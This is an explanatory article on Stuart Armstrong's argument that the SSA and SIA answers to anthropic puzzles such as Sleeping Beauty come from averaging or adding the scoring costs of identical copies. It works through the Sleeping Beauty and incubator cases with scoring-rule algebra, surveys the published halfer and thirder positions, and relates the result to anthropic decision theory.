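# Armstrong's "Anthropic probabilities and cost functions": SSA and SIA as ways of counting the cost of error

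## Sleeping Beauty, two rules for counting observers, and how forecasts are scored

Anthropic probability is the branch of probability theory that deals with people who have to count their own existence as evidence. ("Anthropic" here means "concerning observers" and doesn't refer to the company.) A weather forecaster exists whether or not it rains, but in an anthropic problem the outcome may determine whether the forecaster exists or is awake, and how many people exactly like her are asking the same question. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) uses the example of someone who can be certain of having had parents, simply by being alive, but has to decide what probability to give to having siblings.

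Philosophers mostly answer questions about anthropic probability with one of two rules, SSA or SIA, which give different answers. Armstrong proposes that the answers differ because of an unstated choice about how to count the cost of a wrong prediction when several people make it at once. The usual test case is Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a sleeper and a coin.

### The puzzle and its two answers

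Some researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows the plan in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads? In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Elga (2000) traces the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had come across examples of this kind in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff.

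In the *incubator* variant, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, no Beauty exists before the coin toss. On heads, one person comes into existence in a closed room; on tails, two do, in separate, identical rooms. Each knows the set-up and asks how the coin landed. In either version, a *copy* is any one of the people or awakenings that feel exactly alike from the inside.

People who answer 1/2 are called *halfers*. David Lewis gave the classic halfer argument in a 2001 reply to Elga. On Sunday, Beauty rightly gives heads a probability of 1/2 and knows that she will wake at least once however the coin lands. Waking therefore gives her no new evidence about the coin, so she should not change that probability. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, states the argument using Bayes' theorem. The probability of waking is 1 given heads and 1 overall, so the probability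 of heads stays at 1/2.

*Thirders* answer 1/3. Elga's first, quick argument imagines repeating the experiment many times. In a hundred runs with fifty heads and fifty tails, Beauty wakes fifty times after heads and a hundred times after tails, so a third of her wakings follow heads. Zhang, a halfer, objects that this confuses the weight of an outcome with its probability. Suppose a game pays 1 on heads and 2 on tails. A third of the winnings will come from heads, but the coin still lands heads half the time. The objection seems fair up to a point. The frequency of heads is 1/3 per waking and 1/2 per toss, and counting alone does not show which of the two Beauty should care about.

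Elga's main argument does not rely on repeating the experiment, and it has two steps. First, if Beauty learned on waking that the coin had landed tails, she would know that it was Monday or Tuesday and have no reason to favour either, so tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday must be equally likely. Second, the researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until Monday night to toss it. If Beauty learned on waking that it was Monday, her confidence in heads would then be her confidence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads, which is 1/2. So heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday are also equally likely. All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and only one of them is heads, so her confidence in heads on waking should be 1/3.

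Halfers dispute the second step. Zhang, extending a criticism by Marc Burock, says that Beauty gets her 1/2 on Monday from knowing that the coin is still untossed, which she doesn't know in the original story. The two stories do differ in this way, but Elga needs only that the time of the toss makes no difference to Beauty's confidence on waking, and it is hard to see why it would, since nobody shows her the coin.

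### Two rules for counting observers

Each answer has a general rule behind it. The *self-sampling assumption*, or SSA, has an observer keep the ordinary probability of every world she could be in. Within each world she then treats herself as a random pick from the observers who actually exist there and who belong to her *reference class*, the group among whom she might have found herself. The *self-indication assumption*, or SIA, has her treat herself as a random pick from all the observers who might exist, in every world at once. (Armstrong points out that Bostrom used the name SIA for something narrower, and that the rule as people now use it is Bostrom's SIA and SSA together.)

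The random pick is a figure of speech. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) interprets it modestly to mean that, before you consider what your memories contain, you do not know which of the available sets of memories is yours.

For Beauty, SSA gives the heads and tails worlds probability 1/2 each, then splits the tails world's probability evenly between its two days. SIA gives each of the three possible awakenings probability 1/3, because each has the same ordinary probability of happening, 1/2.

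| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Monday | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, given that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

It helps to write SIA as a formula. If a world *w* has ordinary probability P(*w*) and contains *n*(*w*) copies, then

P_SIA(*w*) = P(*w*) × *n*(*w*) ÷ [the sum of P(*v*) × *n*(*v*) over all worlds *v*].

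SIA weights each world's ordinary probability by *n*, the number of copies it contains, so the probability of heads is (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2), or 1/3. When the reference class contains only the copies, SSA leaves out *n*, so worlds that contain a copy keep their ordinary relative probabilities. If the tails world had a thousand copies, SIA would give heads a probability of 1/1001, while SSA would still give 1/2.

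SSA and SIA can give different probabilities only if the number of copies depends on the outcome. If every world contains the same number, *n* is a common factor in the formula's numerator and denominator, so it cancels. For example, if the researchers wake Beauty twice whichever way the coin lands, there are four possible awakenings, which SIA weights equally. Two of them follow heads, so the probability of heads is 1/2, the same as under SSA. In everyday forecasting, such as predicting the weather, *n* is 1 in every world, so forecasters don't have to choose between the two rules.

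A difficulty specific to SSA is that its answer depends on who belongs in the reference class. Suppose a nurse is awake in the building exactly once, whichever way the coin lands, and the class includes her. Beauty then makes up one of two observers if the coin lands heads and two of three if it lands tails, so finding that she is Beauty and not the nurse is evidence about the coin. The weight on heads is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the weight on tails is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, which makes the probability of heads 3/7. Adding more nurses moves it towards 1/3. SIA gives 1/3 with or without the nurse and, as Armstrong notes, for any class large enough to hold every state the observer could be in. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* reaches a related view of a rule that contains an SSA-like factor, finding that the choice of class does no harm to the substantive conclusions if the class is large enough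 for the question. Armstrong takes the class to be Beauty's own awakenings in the experiment, for which SSA gives the halfer's answer.

### Learning that it is Monday

Halfers disagree about the last row of the table. Suppose Beauty learns, some time after waking, that it is Monday. Armstrong lists three claims that each seem right but cannot all be true: heads should have a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, heads should have a probability of 1/2 once she knows it is Monday, and she should get from the first probability to the second by *conditionalization*, which means striking out whatever the evidence excludes and rescaling the rest. Learning that it is Monday strikes out the Tuesday awakening, which happens only on tails, so conditionalization raises the probability of heads.

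Thirders give up the first claim and move from 1/3 to 1/2. *Lewisian halfers* give up the second and move from 1/2 to 2/3. *Double halfers* say 1/2 both times, so they must give up conditionalization for this sort of evidence. SSA with ordinary updating is a Lewisian rule.

Lewis's 2/3 is awkward if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, because Beauty, knowing that it is Monday, will be 2/3 confident that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet will land heads. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, acknowledge that they have no proof against this answer, but they find it implausible and report that many others do too. Zhang accepts 2/3 for the original story, where the toss has already taken place.

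*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) reviews the published positions and finds that most are thirder, including those of Elga, Cian Dorr, Terence Horgan and Michael Titelbaum. It lists Bostrom, Rachael Briggs, Christopher Meacham and Joel Pust as double halfers, and Lewis, Darren Bradley and Wolfgang Schwarz as Lewisian halfers. Zhang, who does not favor the thirder position, also calls it dominant and places double halfers among the less supported camps, along with those who think the question is ambiguous. Berry Groisman, who is in this last camp, gives the example of a box that receives one green ball on heads and two red balls on tails. After many rounds, the chance that a given round put in a green ball is 1/2, and the chance of drawing a green ball from the box is 1/3.

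Philosophers in general are less decided than the specialists. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, from an online poll of the profession, 27.7% of the 429 respondents to the Sleeping Beauty question accepted or leaned towards one-third, 18.7% accepted or leaned towards one-half, and 53.6% gave some other response. A further 702 people skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

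Walleghem (2026), *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, a doctoral thesis mostly about quantum theory and black holes, includes a chapter arguing for the thirder position. Ackermans' argument supposes that Beauty has a lucid dream on both nights, before any waking. In the dream, the day and the coin are independent, so heads-Monday, heads-Tuesday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday each get probability 1/4. Then the researchers wake her, which rules out heads-Tuesday, and the probability of heads drops to 1/3. (The argument works only if she gets the drug after Monday's waking on heads as well as on tails; otherwise she could learn more from her memories.) A Lewisian can answer that the original Beauty does not dream. Ackermans replies that even a dreamless Beauty can work out what she would have believed if she had dreamt, and asks why she should then believe something else.

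### How to score a forecast

Armstrong's proposal starts from the theory of scoring forecasts, which does not normally involve the number of observers. A *cost function*, or scoring rule, penalizes a forecaster according to how far her stated probability lies from what happened. Suppose she gives rain a probability of *p*. Under the quadratic rule, or Brier score, her penalty is (1 − *p*)² if it rains and *p*² if it stays dry. A forecast of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.01 on a wet day and 0.81 on a dry one.

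Now take a forecaster who really thinks that rain is 80% likely. Her expected cost for stating *p* is

0.8 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.2 × *p*² = (*p* − 0.8)² + 0.16.

A square is never negative, so her expected cost is lowest, at 0.16, when she says 0.8. It rises to 0.25 if she says 0.5 and to 0.20 if she says 1. More generally, if her actual probability is *q* and she states *p*, her expected cost is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *p* = *q*. A rule under which a forecaster does best by stating her actual probability is called a *proper scoring rule*.

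Many reasonable-looking rules are improper. Under the linear rule, the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 − *p* if it rains and *p* if it does not. The same forecaster then expects a penalty of 0.8 × (1 − *p*) + 0.2 × *p* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1. She expects a penalty of 0.32 if she reports her true belief of 80% and 0.20 if she reports 100%, so she reports 100%. Anyone who thinks rain more likely than not will do the same, and anyone who thinks it less likely than not will report 0. Someone who thinks the chance is exactly 50% expects the same penalty whatever she reports.

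Kierland and Monton reject the linear rule for this reason, and they explain the problem with a borrowed distinction between guesses and estimates. Nobody has 3.5 children, so 3.5 would be a silly guess at how many children someone has, but it may be an excellent estimate. A probability is an estimate of a truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false, and the linear rule pushes people to guess that value instead.

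A proper rule can also be used to define a person's probability for an event, as the number she would state to minimize her expected cost. For a single forecaster, this agrees with the ordinary notion of probability. Beauty's case is harder because on tails she states her number twice and is wrong twice. Armstrong took up this case in *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong dated 21 December 2018. He argues that there are no anthropic probabilities until one specifies something about preferences, in particular how to combine the costs to several copies. Averaging those costs over the copies yields SSA, and adding them up yields SIA.

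## How averaging or adding the costs produces the two answers

Armstrong begins with an informal account of probability. Someone who gives an event a probability of 10% expects to see events like it about a tenth of the time. This is clear enough for a weather forecaster, but for Beauty the "I" in "I would expect to see" is ambiguous. It might mean the person awake at this moment, all her copies, or some weighted average of them, and the frequency depends on which is meant.

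His remedy is to replace the expectation with a cost. Let *I* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who states *p* then pays

(*p* − *I*)²,

which is the quadratic rule again. (Armstrong puts a minus sign in front, so that his version is a score to make as large as possible. The best *p* is the same.) When there are several copies, each of them states *p* and each incurs a cost, and the vague question about "I" becomes a question of arithmetic: how do the copies' costs combine into one figure for the world they live in?

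Armstrong considers two methods and calls both natural. Averaging assigns each copy the mean of all the copies' costs. If every copy states the same *p* about the same coin, the mean is (*p* − *I*)², however many copies there are. Adding assigns the world a total cost of *n*(*p* − *I*)² for *n* copies. Armstrong states without a derivation that averaging gives SSA and adding gives SIA. The philosopher Rachael Briggs had already supplied a derivation in *Putting a Value on Beauty*, a doctoral thesis chapter published as an article in 2010.

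### The general result

Take a list of possible worlds. World *w* has ordinary probability P(*w*) and contains *n*(*w*) copies, and *X*(*w*) is 1 if the event happens there and 0 if it doesn't. All the copies state the same *p*, because they have the same evidence and reason about it in the same way. If the costs add up, the expected cost is

the sum over all worlds of P(*w*) × *n*(*w*) × (*p* − *X*(*w*))².

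Let *A* be the sum of P(*w*) × *n*(*w*) over the worlds where the event happens, and *B* the same sum over the worlds where it doesn't. The expected total cost is then

*A*(1 − *p*)² + *Bp*² = (*A* + *B*) × (*p* − *A*/(*A* + *B*))² + *AB*/(*A* + *B*).

Only the squared bracket depends on *p*, so the cost is lowest at *p* = *A*/(*A* + *B*). Written out in full, the best forecast is

*p* = [the sum of P(*w*) × *n*(*w*) × *X*(*w*)] ÷ [the sum of P(*w*) × *n*(*w*)].

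This is the SIA formula, summed over the worlds in which the event happens.

Averaging the cost over the copies removes *n*, so the average cost in any world that contains a copy is (*p* − *X*(*w*))². A world without copies contributes nothing, because nobody there makes a forecast. By the same algebra, the cost is lowest when *p* is the ordinary probability of the event, given that at least one copy exists. SSA gives this answer when the reference class contains only the copies.

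To see what the condition about existence does, suppose an incubator uses a die instead of a coin. A roll of 1 or 2 creates nobody, a 3 or 4 creates one person, and a 5 or 6 creates two. Anyone who finds herself in a room can rule out 1 and 2 under either method. Averaging then gives a probability of 1/2 that there is one person, and adding gives 1/3.

Briggs derives these two formulas by setting the slope of the expected cost to zero, and calls them the Halfer Rule and the Thirder Rule. Briggs weights each world by the forecaster's own probability for it, whereas Kierland and Monton had used objective chances. Briggs points out that a forecaster may not know the objective chances, or may have evidence beyond them. For example, if a trustworthy oracle tells her that a certain carbon-14 atom will decay within three months, she should expect it to decay, however small the chance.

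Every proper rule gives the same answer as the squared cost. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the forecaster's cost is −log *p* if the event happens and −log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, so the expected total cost is −*A* log *p* − *B* log(1 − *p*). The slope is zero where *A*/*p* = *B*/(1 − *p*), which again means *p* = *A*/(*A* + *B*). For any proper rule, call the cost *s*(*p*, 1) if the event happens and *s*(*p*, 0) if it doesn't. The expected total is then *A* × *s*(*p*, 1) + *B* × *s*(*p*, 0). Dividing this by *A* + *B* doesn't change which *p* gives the lowest value, and the result is the expected cost of a lone forecaster whose actual probability is *A*/(*A* + *B*). Because the rule is proper, her expected cost is lowest when she states that probability. The same argument works for averaging, with the *n*s left out.

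With an improper rule, adding or averaging the costs no longer produces the two answers. Under the linear rule, Beauty's expected total cost for giving heads a probability of *p* is 1/2 × (1 − *p*) + 1/2 × 2*p* = 1/2 + *p*/2, so she does best by saying 0, as if tails were certain. Her expected average cost is 1/2 whatever she says, so it gives her no reason to choose one probability over another.

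### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator in numbers

Kierland and Monton did the calculation for Sleeping Beauty in a 2003 preprint, published in 2005, well before Armstrong's post. If Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/3, her cost is (2/3)² = 4/9 on heads and (1/3)² = 1/9 at each of the two wakings on tails. Her expected total cost is 1/2 × 4/9 + 1/2 × 2/9 = 1/3. If she answers 1/2, her cost is 1/4 at every waking, and the expected total is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/4 = 3/8. Averaging the costs over wakings instead of adding them halves the tails cost in each sum, which gives 1/2 the lower expected cost.

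| Beauty's probability for heads | Expected total cost | Expected average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 (about 0.28) |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

They think Beauty may adopt either aim. As with SSA and SIA, the choice matters only if the coin determines how many forecasts are made. In another of their examples, Alice estimates the probability of heads at two different times for a biased coin that lands heads two times in three. Adding her costs instead of averaging them doubles the cost in every world, so both aims lead her to say 2/3.

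The logarithmic version was also on LessWrong before Armstrong's post. In *If a tree falls on Sleeping Beauty*, a user called ata has the experimenters penalize Beauty by the logarithmic rule at every interview and add up the penalties. The best answer is 1/3, with an expected total penalty of about 1.38 bits, against 1.5 bits for 1/2. (If they averaged the penalties instead, the expected penalty would be 1 bit for 1/2 and about 1.08 bits for 1/3.) Similarly, if Beauty wins a dollar each time she names the right side of the coin, always guessing heads earns her 50 cents on average and always guessing tails earns her a dollar. The post recommends that if Beauty hasn't been told how her answer will be graded, she should ask why the experimenters want to know.

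A reader of the same post found a loophole. When Beauty wakes, she looks at her left shoe. If it is tied, she says 50% and unties it. If it is untied, she knows it is Tuesday and the coin landed tails, so she says 0%. Her total penalty is then 1 bit whichever way the coin lands, which is better than any fixed answer does. The trick works because it lets her tell her awakenings apart, and the derivation above assumes that she can't.

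The two answers differ more as the number of copies grows. Suppose that the incubator creates one person on heads and a hundred on tails. Adding gives heads a probability of (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 100) = 1/101, while averaging still gives 1/2. If everybody says 1/2, the total cost is 25 in the tails world and 0.25 in the heads world, so the expected total is about 12.6. If everybody says 1/101, the expected total is about 0.5. The expected average cost, however, is 0.25 for 1/2 and 0.49 for 1/101. Even if the coin lands heads nine times in ten, adding gives heads a probability of only about 8%. Kierland and Monton make the same observation about a version with 999 duplicates, where the number of duplicates outweighs a moderate bias towards heads.

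So far the copies have all made a forecast about the same fact. Armstrong notes that both methods extend to cases where different copies see different things, and the day of the week is such a case, since "it is Monday" is true at one of the tails awakenings and false at the other. If Beauty gives Monday a probability of *m*, her expected total cost is

1/2 × (1 − *m*)² + 1/2 × [(1 − *m*)² + *m*²],

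which is lowest at *m* = 2/3. Averaging replaces the square bracket with half of itself, and the lowest point moves to 3/4. These are the SIA and SSA probabilities for Monday, so the cost method recovers more than the answer about the coin.

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, gets the same figures by asking which beliefs Beauty should plan on Sunday to have when she wakes. If she averages the costs within each outcome, the heads awakening has a weight of 1/2 and each tails awakening has 1/4. If she adds them, all three have a weight of 1/2. These weights add up to more than 1, but because they are equal, each awakening is equally likely.

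### Which copies belong in the average

To add up the costs, we only need to know who makes a forecast, but to average them we also need a number to divide by, and there are several candidates.

Suppose that the reference class in world *w* has *N*(*w*) members, of whom *n*(*w*) are copies of Beauty. The other members' costs don't depend on what Beauty says, so they have no influence on her best *p*. They do enlarge the number she divides by. The part of the average that she can affect is *n*/*N* × (*p* − *X*)², and her best forecast becomes

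*p* = [the sum of P × *n*/*N* × *X*] ÷ [the sum of P × *n*/*N*].

If the reference class includes the nurse from the first section, *n*/*N* is 1/2 on heads and 2/3 on tails, and the formula gives 3/7, as SSA did. If *N* is the same in every world, it cancels, and averaging gives the SIA answer. Using a cost function therefore doesn't remove SSA's reference class problem, because we still have to decide whose mistakes to include.

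The difficulty matters as soon as Beauty learns that it is Monday and states a new probability for heads, *h*. There is one Monday awakening on heads and one on tails, so adding gives 1/2. If she averages, and the Tuesday awakening still counts, then the Monday forecast makes up the whole of the heads average and half of the tails average. The part of her expected cost that depends on *h* is

1/2 × (1 − *h*)² + 1/4 × *h*²,

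and it is lowest at *h* = 2/3. If she averages only over the awakenings that fit what she now knows, Tuesday drops out, the 1/4 becomes 1/2, and the best answer is 1/2.

Schwarz includes both awakenings in the average and gets Lewis's 2/3, even if Beauty learns the day as soon as she wakes. Kierland and Monton leave Tuesday out of the average and get 1/2, accepting that this violates conditionalization. Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, also leaves Tuesday out, and describes averaging as the way to reach double halfing.

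Armstrong's claim that averaging yields SSA therefore needs the qualification that the reference class stays fixed as evidence comes in. If Beauty redefines the class each time she learns something, her answer will match SSA's when she wakes but not by that evening.

On Sunday, Beauty knows that she will next wake on Monday, so she might choose an even narrower class and plan only for the accuracy of her beliefs at that awakening. She would then give heads a probability of 1/2 and be certain that it is Monday, which Schwarz calls *steadfast halfing*. If the coin lands tails, she will also wake on Tuesday and be wrongly certain that it is Monday. Schwarz rejects this plan because Beauty would then hold the same beliefs on both days, and their accuracy on both days should count.

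Schwarz averages over every occasion on which Beauty will next apply the plan she made on Sunday. Ackermans shows that the answer then depends on details of the story that nobody had thought important. In Schwarz's version, the researchers erase Beauty's memory only on tails. In Lewis's version, they erase her memory of Monday whichever way the coin lands. On heads, Beauty then wakes on Wednesday with no memories since Sunday, and her Sunday plan has to cover that waking too. She knows on Wednesday that it is Wednesday, but the extra occasion still halves the weight of Monday in the heads world. The weights are 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so the best answer on waking is 1/3. In Elga's version, the researchers erase her memory of every waking, which adds a Wednesday to the tails world as well. The weights become 1/4 and 1/3, and the answer is 3/7. It is hard to believe that what Beauty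 will remember on Wednesday should affect her opinion on Monday.

In a more extreme example from Ackermans, if the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes on a million successive days and loses her memory after each, but from the third day on she learns the date as soon as she wakes. Her situation on the first two days is the same as in the original story. Because those two days are now a tiny part of the tails average, she should be 99.9998% confident of heads on those days.

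Ackermans proposes averaging only within each group of awakenings that Beauty cannot tell apart, then adding the groups' averages. This gives 1/2 on waking in every version, including the one with a million days. Her answer on Monday depends on when she learns the day. If she learns it as she wakes, she can tell her two tails awakenings apart, so each forms its own group and her best credence in heads on Monday is 1/2. If she learns it a minute later, she has already assigned 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to her three possible awakenings, and conditionalizing on its being Monday raises her credence in heads to 2/3. If on Sunday she cares as much about the accuracy of her beliefs after learning the day as about that of her beliefs on waking, Ackermans calculates that her best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42 under the quadratic rule.

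Adding the costs avoids all these complications. A forecast that Beauty makes on another day, with other evidence, is a separate term in the sum, so it does not change the best answer for the present forecast.

### Repeating the experiment

"Average" can itself mean more than one thing if the researchers repeat the experiment. Suppose they run it over several weeks, with a new toss each week, and Beauty can't tell any of her awakenings apart, even those in different weeks. Each time she wakes, she states a probability that this week's coin landed heads.

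If Sleeping Beauty adds up the costs of all her awakenings, the best answer is 1/3 for any number of weeks, since every week contributes the same expected cost. If she averages the costs within each week and adds the weekly averages, the best answer is 1/2, again for any number of weeks and for the same reason. If she instead takes one average over all her awakenings in the whole series, the best answer depends on the number of weeks.

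Over two weeks, the coin tosses have four equally likely sequences. In each sequence, the pooled average cost depends on the share of Sleeping Beauty's awakenings that fall in heads weeks.

| Tosses | Awakenings | Share in a heads week |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 2 | 1 |
| Heads, tails | 3 | 1/3 |
| Tails, heads | 3 | 1/3 |
| Tails, tails | 4 | 0 |

The best *p* is the mean of the last column, (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0) ÷ 4 = 5/12, or about 0.417. The same method gives 1/2 for one week, 31/80 (about 0.388) for three weeks, and about 0.349 for ten weeks. Bostrom's "hybrid model", the theory behind his double-halfer position, also gives 5/12 for two runs and approaches 1/3 as the number of runs grows.

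The answer drifts towards 1/3 because about half the tosses in a long series land tails, so nearly every likely sequence contains about one and a half awakenings per week. Dividing the total cost by the number of awakenings then means dividing by almost the same number in each case, so the answer that minimises the pooled average is close to the one that minimises the total. A Beauty who averages in this way answers 1/2 if she expects to go through the experiment once, and very nearly 1/3 if she expects to go through it every week for years.

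## The same choice in Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

A forecaster who picks the number with the lowest expected cost is making a decision. Her options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the cost function describes what she wants to avoid. Seven years before the post on cost functions, Armstrong (2011) published *Anthropic decision theory*, a theory of how people should decide when several copies of them face the same choice. He takes no position there on whether the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3, and asks what Beauty should do. The cost-function result is a special case in which she has to name a probability.

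To use anthropic decision theory (ADT), Beauty needs the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, a utility function (a number for how good she considers each outcome) and a list of the decisions linked to hers. She doesn't need a probability that today is Monday. She picks the option with the highest expected utility, assuming that everyone linked to her picks it too.

Two decisions are *linked* if the people making them can be sure of choosing alike, even after both have taken that fact into account. The decisions of identical copies with the same evidence are linked. Beauty and a stranger would both pick up a £20 note, but their decisions are not linked. If Beauty decided to leave the note, her copy would leave it too, but the stranger would still pick it up.

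### A coupon that pays on tails

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she pay for it? If the price is £*x*, she loses *x* on heads, and on tails she gains 1 − *x* at each of two wakings. A *total utilitarian*, who cares about the sum of everyone's gains, values the purchase at

1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

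so she should pay anything up to £2/3. An *average utilitarian* cares about the mean gain. For her the purchase is worth

1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*,

and she should stop at £1/2. These limits are the probabilities that SIA and SSA give to tails, but both calculations use only the ordinary probability of the coin.

Naming a top price for the coupon and stating a probability under the quadratic cost are the same decision. Suppose Beauty has to name her highest price, *p*, before the seller draws the actual price at random between £0 and £1, and she buys whenever the price is below *p*. Her expected gain is *p* − *p*²/2 on tails, which equals 1/2 − (1 − *p*)²/2, and −*p*²/2 on heads. Apart from the constant 1/2, which she can't influence, these are half the quadratic costs of giving tails a probability of *p*, with the sign reversed. Adding or averaging therefore affects both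 decisions in the same way.

Armstrong moved from decisions to scores in *Anthropics and Fermi*, posted on 20 June 2018. People who heard him present ADT often asked what we should really expect to see when we point a telescope at the stars. He answered by scoring each observer's estimate of the probability that her galaxy contains an alien civilization. An observer who chooses her own estimate also determines all the estimates linked to it, and the best choice depends on whether she wants the highest total score or the highest average.

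To argue that Beauty should do what the calculation recommends once she is awake, Armstrong assumes that if two versions of a person have the same knowledge and preferences, neither would give anything up to change the other's decision. In the standard story, Beauty can make the plan on Sunday, when there is only one of her. A total utilitarian who planned on Sunday to buy at 60p and then refused on waking would break this rule, because on Sunday she would have given something up to prevent the refusal. In the incubator case, nobody exists beforehand to make a plan, so Armstrong also assumes that the copies would choose the same way if an extra copy were watching from outside. He expects some readers to find this too strong, so he offers an equivalent assumption, that identical agents should decide as if they were one agent controlling all their decisions.

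The copies need not be perfectly identical. In another of Armstrong's examples, one of the two tails copies dislikes trading and counts any purchase as costing her an extra 5p. At a price of 60p, each expects to lose money if she treats her decision as separate. If they suppose that they are linked, they expect gains of 10p and 5p, so both buy, and the supposition turns out to be true. At 66p the same supposition promises one of them a gain of 1p and the other a loss of 4p. They would choose differently, so they are not linked after all. (The example leaves it unclear whether the copies decide before or after noticing the dislike, as Armstrong remarks in the 2017 revision.)

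### What goes into the average

The £1/2 limit assumes that nobody exists except Beauty's copies. Suppose instead that there are Ω other people, whom the coupon doesn't affect but whom an average utilitarian still has to count. The heads world then has 1 + Ω people and the tails world 2 + Ω, and the purchase is worth

1/2 × (−*x*)/(1 + Ω) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + Ω).

This is zero at *x* = 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). With Ω = 0 the limit is £1/2. With one other person it is £4/7, which matches SSA's probability for tails when the reference class includes the nurse. With ten it is about £0.65, and as Ω grows it approaches £2/3, because the two populations become almost equal. An average utilitarian will therefore bet like a thirder if she counts everyone on Earth, and like a halfer only if she averages over her copies alone.

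Averaging needn't come from an ethical theory, either. Suppose Beauty cares only about some cause and gives it whatever she wins. On tails, her winnings add up over two days, so she should pay up to £2/3. Now suppose she wins textbooks instead, which she has to read at once and which will help her serve the cause after the experiment. On tails, the drug erases what she learned on Monday, so she ends up with one day's learning however the coin lands, and her limit falls to the equivalent of £1/2. Her goal is the same in both cases, but the gains from the two days combine differently.

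### A selfish Beauty

A Beauty who cares only about herself is a harder case, because her copies have different goals and the rule about people with the same preferences no longer applies. In 2011 Armstrong compared a selfish copy to an average utilitarian, who also loses *x* on heads and gains 1 − *x* on tails. He took it as an axiom that people who face the same options, probabilities and payoffs should choose alike, so the selfish Beauty should also pay up to £1/2.

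A reader on LessWrong objected with a case that involves no copying. Someone takes a hundred people off the street, tosses a coin, tells ninety-nine of them how it landed and tells the remaining one the opposite. If you hear "heads", you should surely be willing to pay up to 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. But if a selfish person averages over the people who might be her, she averages over those who heard "heads". They gain 1 − *x* on average if the coin landed heads and lose *x* if it landed tails, so she should stop at 50 cents. Armstrong answered that averaging over all hundred people gives 99 cents. When the reader pointed out that this wasn't the average the paper seemed to call for, Armstrong gave a preliminary reply that a narrower average has to allow for how much more likely a person is to hear "heads" when the coin did land heads. That gives the right answer, but it brings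 back the kind of weighting that the analogy was supposed to make unnecessary.

In another case, a selfish person in the incubator can buy a ticket worth $1 on heads if she learns that she is in Room 1, which is occupied however the coin lands. Before she learns her room, she gives herself only a half chance of being the buyer if the coin lands tails, so she would commit to any price up to $2/3. Once she knows she is in Room 1, she is sure to be the buyer, and her limit falls to $1/2. Armstrong's explanation is that learning the room changes what a selfish person wants as well as what she knows. If she doesn't keep to her commitment, someone may be able to profit from the change. The two prices match the probabilities that Lewisian halfers (2/3) and double halfers (1/2) give to heads on Monday. They differ for the same reason as before, which is that "me" covers both rooms in the first calculation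 and only Room 1 in the second.

In the 2017 revision, Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. A *physically* selfish person cares about one particular body, and a *psychologically* selfish person cares about whoever has her mind. To see how this affects the price, suppose the incubator can make two bodies, A and B. On tails it makes both, and on heads it makes one, chosen at random. The table gives the value of a policy of buying the coupon, first for a physically selfish person who cares about body A and then for a psychologically selfish person, averaged over the copies.

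| Outcome | Probability | Gain to body A | Gain to whoever has her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, A created | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, B created | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both created | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected gain | | 1/2 − 3*x*/4 | 1/2 − *x* |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

Body A does not exist in half the heads worlds, so the physically selfish person has less to lose on heads and bets like a thirder. "Look after yourself" is therefore as ambiguous as the "I" in "I would expect to see".

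Armstrong doubts that selfishness towards one's copies makes sense. In a comment under *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* (2018), he supposes that a machine duplicates you and destroys one copy. This amounts to transporting you, so you should care about whichever copy survives. If both survive, it would then be odd for you not to care about both, or for them not to care about each other. He corrects the last step in a postscript, because the argument shows at most that the copies should want the same thing, which could be whatever is best for copy A.

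### Why the price does not reveal the probability

Outside anthropic problems, a person's bets are good evidence of her probabilities, provided we know roughly what she values. When she has copies, we also need to know how much of the result of their linked decision she counts as hers. When Beauty considers buying a coupon, she may count the whole result or only her share of it. Armstrong calls these total and divided responsibility, and introduces them with a unanimous vote. Each voter can claim total responsibility because the policy would have failed without her, or divided responsibility because she cast one vote among several.

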